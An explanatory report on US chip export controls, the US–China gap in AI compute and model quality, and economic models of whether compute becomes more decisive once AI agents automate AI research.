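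Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. A 2023 rule prohibited exports to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, but did not expressly mention renting time on chips owned by others there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that renting chips this way was always illegal.

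Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

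### The gap in computing power

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) that the top five US developers average about ten times the compute of the top five Chinese ones, and that the US as a whole has about eight times as much as China. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the national ratio at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

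The gap in computing power has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received less than 10% of the new computing power but 18% of the chips, so its average chip was little more than half as fast as the world average.

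IFP's estimates of Chinese compute include chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. In October, IFP put the total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected compute rented abroad to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, which would have been over two fifths of the growth. IFP made this forecast before the November rule.

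Smuggled and rented chips are the hardest parts of China's computing power to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total in April 2026 by adding up the supply of chips, and again by working back from what China's models would need for training and use. Both methods gave the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, but ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within a factor of ten.

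Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Without these chips, an eight-to-one compute gap would be about fourteen to one. Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Rental matters most for training, which needs large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the Chinese compute suitable for the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Such large sites should be easier to police than smugglers.

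### Huawei's chips

Huawei makes China's best-known accelerators, the Ascend series. The specifications of its 910C come close to those of Nvidia's H100, but DeepSeek researchers found it performed only 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The newer Ascend 950 is roughly half as powerful as an H100 and has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300, according to two estimates cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

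The main causes are manufacturing and memory. SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, uses a 7-nanometre process because China cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print finer circuits. Only about 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output even more. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 is usable.

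Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of one version of the Ascend 950 in 2026. Each has half the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal 375,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the computing power in the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

Developers can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calculates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, along with more electricity and more complex engineering. Some American developers are short of power, but China can supply the extra electricity, having added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Its developers are short of chips.

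Training on Huawei's chips has also been difficult. DeepSeek tried it in 2025, failed, and had to delay a model, though Huawei's chips now run DeepSeek V4 for users. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

### How far behind the models are

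Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so studies of open models also show roughly how far China is behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on a fixed index. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so any single figure depends heavily on the date. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

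Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI put the lag for open-weight models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from METR's time-horizon data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

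The lag therefore shrank while the American share of new chips grew. That counts against any simple link between a country's compute and the quality of its best model. But the comparison covers only released models, and American companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

### From a tenfold gap to a lag of months

A large gap in compute can mean a short delay because the leaders' compute grows so fast. Suppose that effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor of g each year for everybody. A developer with 1/r as much as the leader then reaches the leader's present level after

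ln(r) ÷ ln(g) years

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's estimate that the United States has 16 times China's training compute and that this should give it a 13-month lead. These figures imply that g is about 13, as it would be if training compute grew fivefold a year and better methods multiplied that growth by another 2.6. The table shows the lag in months at that rate and at a slower one.

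| Compute gap | Lag if effective compute grows 13-fold a year | Lag if it grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6.5 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 17 |
| 16-fold | 13 | 21 |

If growth slows because the industry runs short of chips or money, the same gap will put a follower further behind.

IFP estimates the actual lag at about 6.5 months, which is what it would expect from a fourfold gap in computing power, and credits distillation with removing the other half of the expected lag. This probably gives distillation too much credit, because some of the reduction could come from clever Chinese methods or uncounted chips.

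The number of chips in a country also matters less than the number in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the US and China both divide their chips among many companies and uses. If China put a quarter of its estimated 4.6 million H100e into one project, that project would have about as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but much less than Anthropic has now.

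### Why the lag is shorter than the gap suggests

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Beijing has rejected such accusations, and in talks that July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Reuters quotes one American official who considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

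Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's answers.

The effects of American companies' improved defences against distillation are more informative. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, fell behind schedule partly because of these defences, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The defences also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. These accounts are anonymous, and Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's design, though a developer could easily have changed its model's design and distilled other models too.

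Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. But American developers can copy such methods once they are published.

Evidence that Chinese developers rented or smuggled chips also weakens the usual claim that they managed without the best hardware. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of training on Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips. American officials have accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in third countries, and China's embassy called the accusation entirely unfounded. If DePue is right, the developers got around the controls, and their models' success is weak evidence of what developers can achieve without such chips.

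Benchmarks probably also understate how far behind followers are, because developers that are catching up can see which tests matter and train for them. Raschka's general index shows about half the lag that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well below the latest American models at cyber tasks, although Kimi K3 ranked near the top of several public leaderboards.

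### What Chinese developers report

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that chip restrictions, not money, are the problem, according to BestHub's *Six Charts Reveal Where the US Leads and China Holds Advantages*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts after the November rule that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects its shortage of computing power to worsen over the next two years. Tang Jie of Z.ai suggested early in 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. By June he was more confident, and said a Chinese company would match Claude Fable before early 2027, the date Elon Musk had predicted.

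Moonshot has the most to lose from the new rule because it prefers to rent computing power abroad. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all overseas computing, the usual six months between major releases could become a year or more, and that capacity within China could not replace what was lost. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

Shortages have affected users for longer. Moonshot admitted within days of launching Kimi K2 in July 2025 that the service was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Publishing the weights helped, because foreign companies with more chips could run the model for customers. RAND argues that America's real advantage is its capacity to run models. With eight times the compute and equally efficient models, American companies could run eight times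 as many AI agents, even if the best Chinese model were just as good.

Controls may not be the only reason for the shortage. Goldman Sachs expected the big American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. That 7.5-to-one ratio is close to the ratio in compute, so lower spending alone might explain why Chinese companies fell behind. But companies also spend less when they cannot buy the chips they want. Liang's remark and the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba asked to install in Southeast Asia suggest that Chinese companies would have bought many more chips if they could.

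### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters of the controls argue that even a temporary delay is worthwhile. ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, every tenth of China's rented compute that the November rule stops will delay the compute available for Chinese frontier models by a little over a month. Stopping half of it would cause a delay of five or six months, though the delay in the models themselves would probably be shorter. Anthropic also wants tighter controls, but it competes with the companies that the controls would hold back.

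The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. It exempts computing used only for recommender systems, such as those that choose videos. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A loose reading of the exemption could therefore exclude much of the rented compute from the rule. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States.

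Opponents reply that the controls have pushed China to do without American chips. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (Hindustan Times, 2025) cites Z.ai, which released a competitive model that runs on only eight H20s despite American sanctions. That figure is for running the model, not training it, so the market figures are better evidence. Huawei took a fifth of China's market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years before. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

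Chinese chipmakers gain market share whenever foreign chips disappear, so a large share of the Chinese market does not necessarily mean a large amount of computing. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed them, so relaxing the controls would probably not have ended its push for domestic chips. The chip controls do guarantee customers for Huawei, but the separate limits on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to supply them.

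American companies have lost sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia says the rule will not reduce its total revenue, because it has a backlog of other orders. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but the rule would reduce Nvidia's revenue if demand elsewhere weakened.

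The controls are likely to hurt Chinese developers most in 2027, after renting computing power becomes harder and before domestic production can replace it. How long the effect lasts depends on production at SMIC and CXMT. If UBS's production forecasts are right, China could meet most of its own demand for chips by 2028. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so Chinese developers would still need many more chips for the same amount of computing.

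## Will compute matter more when AI does AI research?

Compute will probably matter more as AI takes over AI research, because developers will need chips to run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. Today, a developer with ten times a rival's chips may employ no more people. If agents do the work, it can have ten times as many researchers too. How much they achieve depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

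### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per unit of labour. With K as compute for experiments, L as research labour and equal weight on both, research output is

(½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

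When σ is 1, this becomes √(K × L). The table shows the factor by which output rises if labour grows and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 0.5, adding researchers without adding chips can never more than double output, because more and more of them end up waiting for the same chips. Any elasticity below 1 implies a similar ceiling. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

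If agents do all the research, doubling the developer's compute doubles both labour and experiments, so output doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. With a fixed human staff, doubling compute would raise output by only 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 46% at an elasticity of 2.

The developer also has to divide its chips between agents and experiments. Suppose it starts with half for each, and a better model then does ten times as much research per chip.

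| Elasticity | Best share of chips for agents | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5-fold |

At 0.5, the developer's best choice is to move chips from agents to experiments, and output could rise at most fourfold even if agents needed no chips.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each developer chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, which gives

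ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and developers increased their compute per employee more than proportionally. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to a leading model's size instead of operations, since researchers may need an experiment that large to test an idea for such a model. Because models keep growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they have no good substitute. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve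 nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every developer and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Both estimates would be the same with any other constant share, but they could be biased if the true share changed over time. The second estimate is especially fragile because assuming a constant share also means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

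The answer matters because it helps determine whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips. In their model, the growth rate of algorithm quality, A, is proportional to

A^(φ − 1) × (research output)^λ

A φ below 1 means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more agents, so if labour can replace compute, progress accelerates when φ + λ is greater than 1. If both were 0.6, for instance, doubling A would eventually make growth 15% faster. If the elasticity is below 1, research output reaches its ceiling and the same doubling makes growth 24% slower. Acceleration would then require φ to exceed 1, and progress would accelerate without limit even with a constant human staff. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

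Later models have added other possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research per chip from AI that can take over more kinds of task. Tasks are complements in that model, so the ones only humans can do limit overall progress. If people still had to do a tenth of the work in fixed proportion to everything else, research could speed up at most tenfold. The model leaves out compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes it and notes that extra agents are worth less when human labour does not grow with them.

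### Better experiments instead of bigger ones

Those who expect compute to be a bottleneck argue that someone eventually has to test ideas in large experiments, however many AI agents work on them. The usual reply is that with more labour, a developer can produce better ideas, try them at small scale first and choose more carefully which to test further. If one idea in 50 works and better selection raises that to one in 25, the developer finds as many improvements with half the chips. And if it can predict reliably from tests a thousandth of the size of its leading model, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full size.

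Small tests would have understated the transformer's advantage over the older design, though, because that advantage grew with scale. The reply also depends on good judgement, and agents are still weak at that. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, from TechRadar, reports that they struggle to plan experiments and that work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. That would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert does not expect it to make the models dramatically different.

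Agents can also get more work out of existing chips. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, which is like adding about 1,000 chips to a run that uses 100,000. The kernels that OpenAI's agent wrote for its Jalapeño chip produced a larger gain but cover only parts of one model. AI can also help design chips, but a new design adds no compute until the chips are manufactured, while faster code helps immediately.

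### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, working unaided, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for serving models.

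According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that better models may not explain the whole rise, since researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

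The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. GPT-6 Astra's higher price per token explains part of the increase since the summer. But agents' working time, which does not depend on price, rose 11-fold between May and October, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

The heaviest users must pull the average above the median, to at least $3,260 a day per researcher. At $3 an hour each, that would rent 45 H100s around the clock. For every 1,000 researchers, that is 45,000 H100s, or about 5% of the compute that OpenAI probably had for research and development at the end of 2025. The true number of chips is probably smaller, since list prices include a profit.

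Agents' share of compute may not stay that small. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that spending on these agents, measured at list prices, has recently doubled about once a month. Four more doublings would bring the 45,000 H100s to 720,000, so growth at this rate would soon force OpenAI to take chips from experiments or customers.

OpenAI's figures show that research is using more inference, but customers are not necessarily getting less, because the company's total compute has also been growing. There is also no sign yet that agents are crowding out experiments. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as both agent use and compute supply grew. OpenAI expects that compute could become a more important constraint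 as other bottlenecks ease.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If halving both inputs halves a team's output, then losing 30% of its compute cannot reduce its output by more than 30%. That answer implies that the agents raise output by at most a factor of 1.4, though the staff may have been comparing the best agents with older ones rather than with none. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which gives the size of the survey, also reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, so progress was only about 17% faster.

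### Faster progress at Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, and saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months.

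This counts against an elasticity near zero, at which more AI labour could not have sped anything up without more experiments. It does not rule out a value such as 0.5, at which output could double before reaching the ceiling. Compute for experiments may also have grown faster than before. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that view.

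Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right about their own tasks, a limit such as compute, human review or the difficulty of finding ideas could explain why progress only doubled.

### Whether the leaders pull away

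Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI helps build better AI. Epoch AI similarly argues that developers with more chips can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so their models could pull further ahead even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

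If a follower is six months behind and keeps the old pace while the leader moves twice as fast, the follower will be 18 months behind after a year, measured in progress at the old pace. Followers can usually narrow such a gap through distillation, but Anthropic has not released the models behind its acceleration.

Diminishing returns would limit the advantage. If λ were 0.5, ten times the research output would make progress only 3.2 times as fast. The leader would also reach the harder problems first. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Naam likewise argues that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money.

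Forecasts of how quickly this will happen differ by more than a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI has recently excelled, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains that people have missed.

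Ege Erdil, whose work on inference costs appears earlier, expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI research would speed itself up enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

If Patel is right, developers will automate research largely with chips they already have or have ordered, which favours those with the most chips and the biggest contracts today. Erdil's date would leave time for several more generations of chips and for China to build up its own production.
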